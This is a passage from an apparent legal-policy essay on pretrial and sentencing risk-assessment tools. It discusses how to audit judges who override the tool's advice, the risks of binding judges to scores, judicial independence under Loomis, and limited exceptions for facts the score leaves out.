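Auditing individual judges is harder still. For a judge who heard ten white and ten Black defendants from this group, the estimated gap would have a standard error of about 21 points, which is larger than the gap itself. If a court ranked its judges on such estimates, the differences between them would mostly be due to chance. It would help to use several years of cases, and to use a judge's figures only to decide whether to review that judge's files.

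Audits can also backfire. If a court cares only about closing the gap, judges can close it by denying leniency to 30 of the white defendants, which helps no Black defendant. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, fear of audits is one reason judges follow bad advice. If an audit examined only overrides, judges would learn that agreeing is safe. Audits should therefore also sample decisions that matched the advice, and report good overrides as well as bad ones.

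### Binding judges more closely to the tool

If most judges make worse decisions when they override the advice, a legislature might prefer to restrict overrides instead of supervising them. The mid-Atlantic study is the best evidence for this, and the Virginia simulations and RAND's study suggest that following lenient advice more often could also reduce incarceration. Following the advice more closely would also make similar cases more likely to end the same way.

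The evidence on restricting overrides depends on the tool. In Dane County, binding the judge to the tool's recommendations would have increased needless cash bail without clearly reducing misconduct. Restrictions can also keep a harsh policy in place, as supervisors' control over release decisions helped to do in US immigration detention.

Judicial independence protects judges from pressure over individual cases, but it has never freed them from general rules. Legislatures already set maximum sentences and sometimes minimum ones, and a public grid passed by a legislature resembles those rules. The common objection that a grid undermines judicial independence is much stronger if a vendor or an agency can change the cut-offs without a vote, because a software update could then change the outcome of thousands of cases. Binding a sentencing judge to a score would also conflict with Loomis, under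 which a score may not be the determinative factor.

The objection from *individual justice* is that people deserve a decision about their own circumstances, including ones that no rule anticipated. Green discusses it as part of a long-running debate about how far officials should follow rules or use discretion. A judge bound to the score could not have made an exception for the 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack. But discretion serves individual justice only when judges use it for reasons relevant to the case. A defendant who stays in jail because the judge is still thinking about someone else's violent crime has not received an individual decision.

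A legislature could restrict only some overrides. It could require judges to follow the tool's advice only when that advice is lenient, which would protect defendants from needlessly harsh overrides and still let judges show mercy. But a judge could not then detain someone over a credible threat that the score leaves out. Allowing exceptions only for facts outside the score would solve that problem and stop judges from counting a criminal record twice. The better mid-Atlantic judges seemed to gain their advantage from such facts, but the weaker ones seemed to misjudge them, so the list of permitted exceptions would need testing, just as the factors in the score do.
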